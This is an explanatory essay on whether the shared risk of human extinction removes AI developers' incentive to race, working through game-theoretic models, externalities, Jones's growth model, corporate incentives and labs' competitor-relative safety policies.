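# Does the risk of human extinction make racing irrational for each AI developer?

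## The argument that developers who would die too have no reason to race

Several companies, with governments behind them, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Many AI researchers think this could end very badly. Katja Grace, who studies expert opinion on AI, reported in Time that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

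Here, a catastrophe is an outcome of AI development that kills everyone, including the people who built the system. A developer is whoever decides whether an AI project races, which may be a person, a company or a state. Racing means developing advanced AI faster, or with fewer precautions, than one would without a rival. Restraint means going slower, taking more precautions or stopping.

The usual explanation for why developers would race toward something that might kill them is that they are trapped. Sharpe (2025) wrote in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that everyone might privately think it madness to race without safety guarantees, while nobody wants to be the one who urges caution. Sharpe blames commercial competition, money, military advantage and a culture that treats technological progress as inevitable. The title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's report for the US research organization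 RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, refers to the best-known trap of this kind in game theory.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, disputed this in a comment under Sharpe's essay on 11 May 2025. Drawing on a growth model by the economist Chad Jones, Barnett argued that extinction differs from ordinary industrial harm because developers can't shift it onto others. A system that destroyed the world would kill its own engineers and investors too. The main benefits would also be widely shared, since higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs would reach people outside the lab that finished first. The companies also hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out. On this account, each lab picks the pace at which the extra benefit stops being worth the extra risk. Barnett described what looks like a race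 as "epistemic, not game-theoretic", because labs choose different speeds when they make different estimates of how much growth matters and how sharply danger rises with capability.

One of those two numbers, how much growth matters compared with a chance of dying, depends on what a person wants rather than on facts, so two lab heads could agree on every forecast and still choose different speeds. Barnett also claims only that each lab's calculation contains "a big slice" of society's. That leaves room for a gap between the two, and the size of the gap matters a good deal.

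The argument had already appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk. A commenter called wobblz had objected to an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, arguing that developers face a classical prisoner's dilemma, in which individuals do best by betraying the group. Someone replied that defecting in this case lowers the defector's own payoff, because it raises the defector's chance of an early death. They described a capabilities researcher (one who works on making AI more powerful) repeatedly shooting himself in the foot while complaining that his selfish incentives don't match the collective good. They attributed most of the problem to ignorance and poor reasoning about new risks, and little of it to real conflicts of interest.

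Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Grace suggests that if AI is dangerous enough to be a net loss for any particular individual, spreading good information might achieve much of what a treaty would, but leaves open whether it is that dangerous.

In a 2023 Time article, Grace offered another analogy, in which a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob. The analogy supports Barnett less than it appears to, because the sprinter knows the ice may break and runs anyway because of Bob. Grace also pointed out that payoffs to a player can differ from payoffs to society. It may not matter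 much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a lot.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument needs more than its supporters usually state.

1. A catastrophe would kill the developer that caused it, and the developer counts that as a very large loss.
2. One developer's racing adds enough to the probability of catastrophe for that loss to weigh in the decision.
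3. The benefits of advanced AI reach everyone, so a developer gains little by being the one that wins.
4. Waiting costs the developer little, and a death some years off weighs nearly as much as a death tomorrow.
5. What the developer stands to gain and lose is close to a scaled-down copy of what everyone stands to gain and lose.

According to this argument, a developer that judges the danger correctly has no selfish reason to race, so any developer that does race must have misjudged the danger.

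Barnett argues explicitly that developers would share the losses and benefits with everyone else, and infers from this that the private and social calculations are similar. Barnett does not discuss how much difference one lab makes. The argument also doesn't need the premise about waiting, because a lab eager for medical breakthroughs may have good reason to move fast and would do so even without a rival. The foot-shooting comparison is more demanding because it requires that racing leave the racer worse off.

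### Harm that falls on others

An externality is a harm or benefit to others that someone does not count when choosing how to act. Barnett's contrasting example is a factory that dumps effluent into a river. Suppose treating the effluent would cost the factory's owner $1 million a year, and leaving it untreated costs the people who fish downstream $5 million. The owner dumps it because the $5 million loss falls on others. This choice does not depend on a false belief about the river, so better information about the river would not change it.

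If the owner also owned the whole fishery, the $5 million loss would fall on the owner, who would then pay the $1 million for treatment. Barnett places AI labs roughly in this position. But an owner with one percent of the fishery would lose only $50,000 by dumping and save $1 million, and so would keep dumping even while sincerely objecting to the pollution. The fact that developers would die with everyone else shows that they bear some of the loss from extinction, but not how much.

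### Three games

One can compare risky choices by calculating the expected value of each, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Someone who pays 1 to enter a gamble with even odds of gaining 10 or losing 10 has an expected value of −1.

Grace's essay gives simple stakes for two states, A and B, that each choose whether to build a powerful technology. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that builds alone takes 10 from the other. If both build, neither takes anything. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

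If there is no danger of catastrophe, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather neither raced than both did.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Now suppose that if anyone builds, everything has a 50 percent chance of being destroyed, a loss of 10 for each side. Building alone then has an expected payoff of −1. The game is now a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma or assurance game, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is to restrain or to race.

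| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

With these stakes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until the danger reaches 45 percent, and a stag hunt from there to 90 percent. The danger has to exceed 90 percent before restraint is best whatever the rival does, which is the situation of the man shooting himself in the foot. Grace says the stakes are made up, so the percentages don't carry over to real AI, but the order in which the games appear as danger rises is useful.

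*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general version. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss in a catastrophe, both measured from a world where nobody builds, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival.

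*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes the commentator Hunter Ash's case for racing, which it quotes at length. Ash argues that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a state that held back could not retaliate against a rival that secretly succeeded in building it. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. By the formula, that is true only for someone who thinks winning would be at least as good as catastrophe would be bad.

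The formula doesn't refute Ash's point that a developer can race without being mistaken about the danger. This can happen in a stag hunt. In the second table, A does better by racing if A thinks B is more than 20 percent likely to race. Both states could correctly believe that building brings even odds of death, and both could prefer that nobody build, yet both could build because of what they believe about each other. So Barnett's contrast between a disagreement about facts and a strategic trap is not a strict either-or, because estimates of the danger help determine which game the developers are in, and some of those games are traps.

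The third game is chicken, in which each developer does best by choosing the opposite of what the other does. It can arise when one developer could race fairly safely but two could not, perhaps because a lone racer's lead leaves time for precautions. In one example, the stakes are the same as before, a lone racer runs no risk, and two racers are certain to cause catastrophe.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
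|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, −10 | −11, −11 |

Each side now wants to convince the other that it will race no matter what. Death has to be nearly certain before it deters either side, because defeat and death are equally bad in this example. If defeat were a loss of 2 instead of 10, any risk above 10 percent from joint racing would be enough.

### What "irrational" means, and how to test for it

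Racing is irrational for a developer if it is worse than restraint by that developer's own values and beliefs. A company head who cares little about dying and a great deal about a place in history may race rationally, though most people would still call it wrong. Two states that race in a prisoner's dilemma leave everyone worse off, including themselves, but each acts rationally. A lab that sincerely but falsely believes the danger is tiny is mistaken about the world, but its decision to race follows from its beliefs. Barnett's explanation of racing allows for such mistakes, so even if Barnett is right, "irrational" may be the wrong word for labs that make them.

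The test that follows from this definition is short. Racing pays when its expected gain exceeds own contribution times private loss:

*G* > *c* × *L*

*G* is what racing adds to the developer's prospects in futures without a catastrophe, weighted by how likely those futures are, minus what the developer gives up to race. *c* is the developer's own contribution, the difference its racing makes to the probability of catastrophe, given what the others do. *L* is its private loss, what it would lose in a catastrophe, by its own values. *L* may be enormous but has to be finite, because a person who treated death as infinitely bad would not accept even the small risk of crossing a road.

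In the stag hunt table, *G* is 4 for state A whether B restrains or races, because racing gives A a 50 percent chance of ending up 10 better off than by holding back, minus the building cost of 1. If B restrains, A's racing raises the probability of catastrophe from zero to 50 percent. *c* × *L* is then 0.5 × 10, or 5, which is more than *G*, so A should hold back. If B races, the probability is already 50 percent and A's racing doesn't raise it. *c* × *L* is then zero, so A should race, even though its values and its opinion of the technology are the same in both cases.

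A critic of Barnett can dispute each part of the test. A developer that expects great wealth or power from winning, or that dreads the values of whoever would win instead, has a large *G*, and the prospect of dying along with everyone else may not outweigh it. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, accepts that these are the right terms for the dispute and argues that supporters of racing overestimate the private benefits, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives.

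A developer who is old, or who values later years much less than earlier ones, has less to lose in a catastrophe. The same developer may also gain more from medical advances that come soon.

Each developer also contributes only a small part of the risk, which is easiest to see in the case of a single employee. *Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers?* considers a researcher who could earn $90,000 a year working independently on AI safety or $250,000 making AI more capable. If this researcher valued their own life at $10 million, the extra $160,000 would outweigh the danger to them unless that year's choice changed the probability of catastrophe by at least 1.6 percentage points, a huge effect for one person to have. The essay argues on similar grounds that the value people usually put on their own lives probably would not justify giving up the higher salary for an average researcher.

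For the same researcher, the private value of choosing the safety job can fall far short of its social value. If the lives of all 8 billion people are valued at $10 million each, the safety job is worth the lost pay once the choice changes the probability of extinction by just two in a trillion. The range between this threshold and the researcher's private one is very wide, and within it, taking the capabilities job is rational for the researcher but bad for everyone else, even though the private calculation already includes the researcher's own death.

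## Working out who bears the loss

The claim that developers would bear the full loss from extinction is true if it means that they would lose everything they have to lose, but false if it means that the whole loss would fall on them. Unlike Barnett's factory owner, developers can't escape the harm, but they would still inflict it on about 8 billion people who had no part in the decision.

Other people's deaths are an externality unless the developer counts them when it chooses, even if the developer would die too. A minibus driver who speeds with nine passengers risks his own life, but if a crash kills everyone aboard, nine of the ten deaths are other people's. An AI developer is like a driver with 8 billion passengers. If every life counts equally, one person's private loss is one part in 8 billion of the social loss, and an even smaller share if people not yet born are included.

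A developer may also care about family, friends and strangers, and harm to them is then part of the developer's private loss. If the developer cared about every stranger as much as about themselves, there would be no externality. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives a reason not to count on this, which is that the personal loss from adding to the risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future.

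*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but each rival suffers a loss of *D* if it isn't. A first mover who counts its own loss in full weighs the expected prize against the chance of catastrophe times *D*. A planner acting for both rivals has to count *D* twice. Suppose *D* is 100, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and development costs nothing. The first mover then breaks even on a prize of about 11, and the planner on about 22. For any prize in between, a developer that fully accounts for its own destruction still deploys too early for the pair. With more than two parties to protect, the planner's break-even prize would be higher still.

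### Why extinction differs from pollution

Barnett is right that extinction is an unusual kind of harm and that it is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's suffering from it does not reduce anyone else's. By contrast, a fixed amount of factory smoke thins as it spreads, so an owner who lives in a large town breathes very little of it. If the world's population doubled, the social loss from extinction would double, but the developer's private loss would stay the same. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that the risk is non-excludable, which means that nobody can arrange to be spared.

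So a developer would bear only a tiny share of the total loss, but that share would include their own life. The owner of one percent of the fishery, by contrast, had little to lose by dumping.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much reducing this risk is worth. US agencies value an average American life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up roughly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. His baseline calculation is entirely selfish, giving no weight to future generations. It assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years and that spending could halve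 it. The best level of spending is still 15.8 percent of national output.

That is what people should spend if they all spend together. In Jones's equations the risk falls with the total that everyone spends, so a person who spent $100,000 alone would buy almost no safety. Everyone in the model therefore has a strong selfish reason to want the risk reduced but little selfish reason to pay for it alone. So we can't tell from the size of a developer's private loss whether its choice will be good for other people.

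### When the developer's choice still matches society's

A developer can choose as society would want without bearing the whole social loss, as long as it trades speed against safety at the same rate as society does. Similarly, a minibus driver who trades time against safety at the same rate as the passengers will drive as they want, even without loving them.

The condition follows from the test for racing, *G* > *c* × *L*, which sets the developer's gain against its own contribution times its private loss. Write *G*ₛ for the total gain to everyone from that developer's racing, and *L*ₛ for the social loss. Society comes out ahead when *G*ₛ > *c* × *L*ₛ. Dividing each side by the loss gives two limits on the risk:

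The developer races if *c* < *G* / *L*

Society gains if *c* < *G*ₛ / *L*ₛ

The same *c* appears in both lines because there is only one catastrophe. The two choices therefore agree at every level of risk if *G* / *L* equals *G*ₛ / *L*ₛ, which means the developer's share of the gain has to equal its share of the loss. That share can be any size, whether one in ten or one in 8 billion.

If the developer's ratio is higher than society's, the developer will race at some levels of risk where racing makes society worse off. If the ratio is lower, the developer will hold back at some levels of risk where society would gain from racing. For example, an inventor whose customers get nearly all the benefit of an invention may hold back when everyone else would like the inventor to go ahead.

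Suppose each of the ten people on a minibus would lose 100 in a fatal crash, and driving faster saves each of them time worth 2 on average. The driver stands to gain 2 and lose 100, so he speeds if doing so adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of a crash. The whole group stands to gain 20 and lose 1,000, so its limit is also 2 percentage points. The driver therefore picks the speed his passengers would have picked, even though he thinks only of himself and nine-tenths of the harm would fall on them.

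Now suppose the driver charges each passenger 1 for the faster ride. Each passenger's gain falls to 1 and the driver's rises to 11, more than half of the total, which is still 20. The group's limit stays at 2 percent, but the driver's limit rises to 11 percent. The table gives each person's expected result if speeding adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a fatal crash.

| How the gain divides | Driver | Each passenger | All ten |
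|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | −3 | −3 | −30 |
| Driver takes 11 of 20 | +6 | −4 | −30 |

The driver slows down when the gains are equal but speeds when there are extra fares, even though the danger to his life is the same and he takes full account of it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this formally with three AI labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Gan asks how much hazard a month's delay must remove for a lab to accept it. (Hazard here is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.) Three labs bound by a common rule would accept the delay if it removed at least 0.25 percent of hazard. Three labs that choose separately, with no prize for arriving early, would require 0.75 percent, because each gets the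 benefit of its own earlier arrival and ignores the danger to the other two. If there is also a prize that goes more often to labs that arrive early, they would require 8.3 percent.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 12 percent if the labs choose separately without the prize, and to 6 percent under the common rule. In a milder scenario, where full-speed racing carries a 25 percent chance, racing labs accept a hazard of 1.7 percent per month instead of 8.3 percent, still about seven times what they would accept under a common rule.

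Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and research at one lab speeds up all of them equally. The labs go back to accepting a month's delay to avoid 0.25 percent of hazard, as they would under the common rule. Gan describes each lab in this case as bearing all the hazard that its research adds, but each lab still counts only the loss of its own stake. Its choice matches the common rule because the benefits of its research now reach the other labs in the same proportion as the danger does. Gan leaves out what people outside the labs would lose and what they would gain as customers, so the common rule suits the three companies but might not suit the rest of the world.

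The same thing happens to Tan's two rivals if they split the prize equally. The first mover gets half the gain and half the loss so, ignoring development costs, it deploys when the planner would. It also has no reason to hurry, because it would get the same share if it came second.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that no developer knows beforehand who will win, and concludes that even the current leaders face expected losses from an uncoordinated race. This uncertainty is a good reason to sign an agreement to slow down. A developer with a one-in-three chance of winning can expect a third of the prize, as it would under an equal split, whether all three developers race or all three go slowly. But uncertainty is a much weaker reason to slow down alone, because a developer that races raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances.

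If gains are measured in money, AI seems far from meeting the equal-share condition. In a world of 8 billion people, a developer who captured even one-millionth of the total gain would have a share of the gain 8,000 times as large as its share of the loss. But *G* is the gain by the developer's own values, and a billion dollars is not worth a billion times as much to its owner as one dollar. How far the developer's interests diverge from society's depends heavily on how fast extra money loses its value, which also drives the results of the model that Barnett relies on.

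### Charles Jones's model

The model comes from a working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, later published in a journal as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. The figures here are from the working paper. Jones supposes that advanced AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years, but that each year of using it carries some chance, say 1 percent, that everyone dies. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up". A social planner, the economists' term for a single decision-maker acting for the good of the whole population, chooses how long to use the AI.

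The planner stops when another year of growth is no longer worth another year of risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. A year of growth adds 10 percent, so the planner goes ahead. If the risk were 2 percent a year, it would be as bad as losing 12 percent, and the planner would never start.

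As people get richer, life becomes worth more to them compared with further consumption, and eventually even the 1 percent risk is too much. How soon that happens depends on how wellbeing, which economists call utility, rises with consumption. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Jones uses a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 for log utility and higher when the value falls faster. For any γ above 1, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however rich a person gets. On Jones's numbers with γ at 2, an average American today is already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling.

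With log utility, the planner uses the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that period is about one in three. With γ at 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction for a 57 percent rise in consumption. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, accepting a 2 percent chance of extinction.

In a second version of the model, the extinction risk comes all at once, and the AI may also make people live longer. Jones calculates the largest risk the planner would accept. "Longer lives" in the table means the yearly death rate from other causes falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

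| Utility curve | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, going from fast growth to infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The calculation treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than certain death for a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people feel extinction is worse than that, and they would accept less risk than the table shows.

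Longer lives are also the gain that best fits Barnett's picture. Although a winning developer can collect the income of a million people, it can't live their extra years, and a treatment that doubles lifespans would probably reach people outside the winning lab. If a developer mainly hopes for a longer life, its share of the gain may be close to anyone else's.

Even where nobody is racing, Jones observes, poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI. By the formula, with γ at 2, an average American should accept up to about a 1.7 percent chance of extinction for one year of 10 percent growth. Somebody on half the average consumption should accept 4 percent, and somebody who consumes a hundred times the average should accept about 0.014 percent. The richest of the three should turn down even infinite wealth if the risk were above 0.07 percent. This supports Barnett on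 one point. A founder who is already rich, has preferences like these and cares only about what money can buy could gain almost nothing worth dying for, and may be more cautious than the world's poor would like. With log utility, the same founder should instead accept any risk short of certain death for infinite wealth.

Barnett can't rely on the model to answer the question of traps, because Jones assumes the equal-share condition by giving every person the same consumption. The size of the population appears in the planner's sum and then cancels out since, as Jones explains, everyone benefits from the growth and everyone suffers if the world ends. Anyone in the first version of the model who had to decide on behalf of everybody would therefore make the planner's choice for purely selfish reasons.

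Barnett mentions that the model has a planner in it, but argues that the logic of the tragedy of the commons doesn't apply, since nothing in the mechanism lets one party take the upside while another bears the downside. That is because the planner is the only party making decisions. With no rival who might get ahead or add to the risk, the model can't show that rivals would avoid the tragedy of the commons. Jones doesn't claim that it does. The paper is about how much danger would be worth accepting, and Jones expressly sets aside in the conclusion how anyone could shut AI down.

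Barnett can still argue that a developer would choose much as the planner does if its gains resembled an average person's. That argument depends on how the gains are divided, which requires evidence from outside this model.

### A person's loss and a company's loss

This report has so far treated a developer as a person who could die. But companies make many of the decisions to race, and it isn't obvious whose losses those decisions reflect. The chief executive and individual shareholders would die in a catastrophe, but the managers' job is to look after the shareholders' investment. Some shareholders, such as pension funds, have only that investment to lose.

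A company, as a legal person, ends if it goes bankrupt, just as it would if humanity went extinct. Suppose a company is worth 100 if it wins the race, and nothing if a rival overtakes it or everyone dies. If it goes slowly, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and adds no danger, so its expected value is 30. If it races, it has a 50 percent chance of winning if no catastrophe comes first. Racing is therefore better for the company until the probability of catastrophe reaches 40 percent, where the expected value of racing is also 30 (a 60 percent chance of survival times 50).

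If the chief executive has the same payoffs as the company, plus 1,000 for staying alive whoever wins, going slowly is worth 1,030 and racing is worth 1,050 if there is no catastrophe. The chief executive should then refuse to race once the probability of catastrophe passes about 2 percent. Between that level and 40 percent, racing is in the company's interest but not the chief executive's. The company can accept so much risk because it will most likely end up worthless if it goes slowly, and extinction would leave it no worse off than that.

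The labs in Gan's model are companies of this kind. A catastrophe reduces their value to zero, and the calculation leaves out the lives lost. In the main scenario, a lab that wins is worth four times as much as a lab that loses, and racing leads to catastrophe 75 percent of the time. The more a lab would be worth after losing the race, the more reason it has to avoid a catastrophe. If the winner is worth only twice as much as a loser, and early arrival improves the odds as much as before, the labs slow down and the figure drops to about 49 percent.

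States can be in a similar position. Tan writes that the first country to achieve AGI would extinguish the sovereignty of the second, and that nations will therefore prefer a slim chance of survival to certain doom. In Tan's equations, though, coming second is less bad than catastrophe, since a country that comes second to a safe AGI gets nothing, while a country in a catastrophe loses *D*. Leaders who care only about the survival of their regime might see the two outcomes as equally bad. But their citizens could survive a loss of sovereignty and not extinction, so it matters whether "the state" means the government or the people in it.

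The usual way to make a company take account of harm to others is to make it pay for that harm. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay damages or collect them. Even for a smaller disaster, a fine that exceeds everything the company owns deters it no more than bankruptcy does. Tan suggests that developers put up money before they deploy AGI and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. In the two-party model, the deposit would have to equal both parties' losses to make the first mover's incentives fully match the planner's. Tan concedes that this would exceed the balance sheet of any company or state, but argues that a smaller deposit would still deter somewhat.

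In a comment under Sharpe's essay, Barnett replies that people make the decisions, that founders and employees live in the "metaphorical blast radius" like everyone else, and that the labs' equity would vanish too.

The point about lives is good if the founder really controls the company. In the example, such a company would stop racing at a risk of 2 percent instead of 40, unless its founder wanted something from winning that the example leaves out. The point is weaker if the directors can replace a cautious chief executive with a bolder one. The directors have lives to lose too, but each may think a single vote, or a single company, makes little difference to the danger.

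The point about equity supports Barnett's argument much less. Developers also lose their equity if their company falls behind and fails, so the fear of losing it can push them to race as easily as to be careful. A developer who worried only about equity would behave like the company in the example and race at risks of up to 40 percent. Losing their shares adds almost nothing to the loss for somebody who has already counted their own death.

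*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence of how people behave when they do carry a risk themselves. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, where unsafe development was faster and paid better. They often chose the unsafe option even in the version with the highest private risk, which could reach 90 percent. But they were playing for a payoff in a game, so their choices are better evidence of how people treat a financial stake than of how founders would treat their own lives.

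## Estimating how much one developer's restraint changes the risk

Even a developer that would die in a catastrophe needs to estimate how much its own choice changes the chance of one. Suppose it thinks catastrophe is 20 percent likely if it races and 18 percent likely if it holds back, because its rivals will carry on either way. If it counts catastrophe as a loss of 100 and the benefit of racing as a gain of 5, the extra 2 percentage points of risk add an expected loss of 2. That is less than the gain, so by its own values the developer should race.

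People often mistakenly multiply the private loss by the total risk. That gives an expected loss of 20, which makes racing look absurd, but the lab would face 18 of that 20 even if it held back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* comes close to this mistake when it weighs the overall risk against the competitive gains and calls the race "irrational for all participants". That conclusion is reasonable if all the participants decide together, but a lab deciding alone could remove only its own part of the risk.

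Rounding the 2 points down to zero is also a mistake. "Someone else will build it anyway" is a forecast that can be wrong, because rivals sometimes run out of money or change their minds. When a developer's own loss from extinction would be very large, even a small change in the risk can determine whether racing is rational.

The risk a lab adds also depends on how the dangers from different labs combine. If the risk comes only from the first AGI, a lab that wins the race replaces its rival's risk with its own, so it adds only the difference between the two. But if every powerful system is a separate danger, the lab adds nearly all of its own risk to the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, a second such model could double that chance.

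### How small additions build up

Carl Shulman, a co-author of one of the first formal models of AI races, replied in the same forum thread to Barnett's claim that each lab already counts "a big slice" of the social cost. Shulman wrote that a developer facing competition counts only the risk it adds beyond its competitor's, not the whole risk it imposes on the world. He imagined a lab head reasoning that "if AI wipes out humanity I'm just as dead either way", that rivals are at least as dangerous, and that a little more risk is worth taking for a better chance of winning.

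When one lab adds a little risk, all the others bear it too, and each can use the same reasoning to add more. Suppose five labs are evenly matched, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Any lab can take a shortcut that adds 2 percentage points to the risk and gives it an advantage worth 3. The first lab to do so has an expected loss of 2 and a gain of 3, so it comes out ahead by 1. The other four now face a 2 percent risk that they can't remove, and each would still come out ahead by 1 by taking the shortcut.

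When all five labs have cut the corner, the risk is 10 percent and nobody has an advantage. Each lab is 10 worse off than at the start, but a lab that went back to being careful alone would gain 2 from the lower risk and lose 3 by falling behind. Shulman thinks labs could in this way reach risks that are very high by their own estimates, and that the least worried labs make things worse by setting a high baseline.

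In reply, Barnett accepted that competition can lead labs to take more risk, but doubted that it pushes them far from the pace society would choose. The answer could depend on the number of labs. If the example had two labs instead of five, the same choices would leave each lab 4 worse off instead of 10.

Several companies have put reasoning like Shulman's into their published safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six AI companies had safety frameworks that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception to cover a rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent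 safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

OpenAI's policy of April 2025 had a similar clause with more conditions. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

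Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that protecting the worker there would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. But an owner who wanted only to avoid a pointless expense chose correctly, even though the five owners together killed the worker.

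The asbestos example is an extreme case because each owner's contribution is exactly zero. Something similar would happen in AI if the most reckless developer alone determined the risk, since more careful developers could do nothing to lower it.

### An engineer, a chief executive and a leading lab

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an OpenAI researcher who recognizes the danger might reason about whether to resign. The researcher might think that OpenAI would probably destroy the world even if they left, that Google would do it instead if OpenAI shut down, and that the job pays a six- or seven-figure salary.

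The researcher adds little to the risk, partly because somebody else would take the job if they left. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lab's racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk, that 2,000 researchers share responsibility for that equally, and that a replacement would be four-fifths as productive. By staying, one researcher then adds two in a million to the probability of catastrophe. With a life valued at $10 million, as before, that is a cost of $20. Even if the researcher's contribution were a thousand times larger, the cost would be only $20,000.

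This doesn't hold for everyone on the staff. A researcher may speed up the whole field by finding an important method a year before a replacement or anyone else would have.

A group of engineers can also achieve things that one engineer can't. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An engineer can sign the petition and stay in the job without contradiction, because the framework is meant to restrain every lab at once, while a resignation would barely slow one lab.

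The belief that everyone will probably die anyway, which some people give as a reason to race, doesn't justify racing for a prize that a lab can collect only if humanity survives. If rivals have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone whatever the lab does, the lab's own system can do further harm only in the other half of futures, but the lab can also collect its prize only in that half. The expected harm and the expected prize both fall by half, so the comparison between them doesn't change. This argument doesn't apply to salary and fame, which people can enjoy before the catastrophe. The supplement describes such game-theoretic explanations as somewhat overdone, and puts more weight on unwarranted optimism and on researchers having grown used to extreme risks.

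A chief executive contributes much more, because they decide how the whole company divides its money and computing power between speed and safety. If the directors would support a decision to slow down, the chief executive's choice accounts for the company's full 2 percentage points of risk, or $200,000 at the same value of life. If there is an even chance that the directors would instead appoint a successor who raced just as hard, the figure is $100,000, which is 5,000 times the engineer's. A rich chief executive might also value their own life at far more than $10 million.

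The founder of a new company has less excuse than either of them. Elon Musk, who had warned for years about the dangers of AI before starting an AI company, said in June 2025 that AI was happening whether he worked on it or not, so "you can either be a spectator or a participant". But a founder who never starts a company leaves no position for someone else to take. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed and the risk from AGI rises. A new lab can therefore make its rivals more dangerous, in addition to the danger it poses itself.

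The leading lab has the most influence over what rivals do. For example, many labs had thought of using reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing before answering, but most weren't persuaded to put large resources into it until OpenAI released o1 in 2024. When a leader shows that something works, its followers don't have to find out for themselves. An estimate of how much the leader adds to the risk has to include this effect, even if the leader's own systems are safe.

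The same is true of safeguards. If several companies let themselves lower their safeguards when a rival does, the first company to lower them may lead all the others to do the same. Williams and colleagues warn of this. If it happens, a lab that called its added risk small because it counted only the danger from its own model will have left out most of its contribution.

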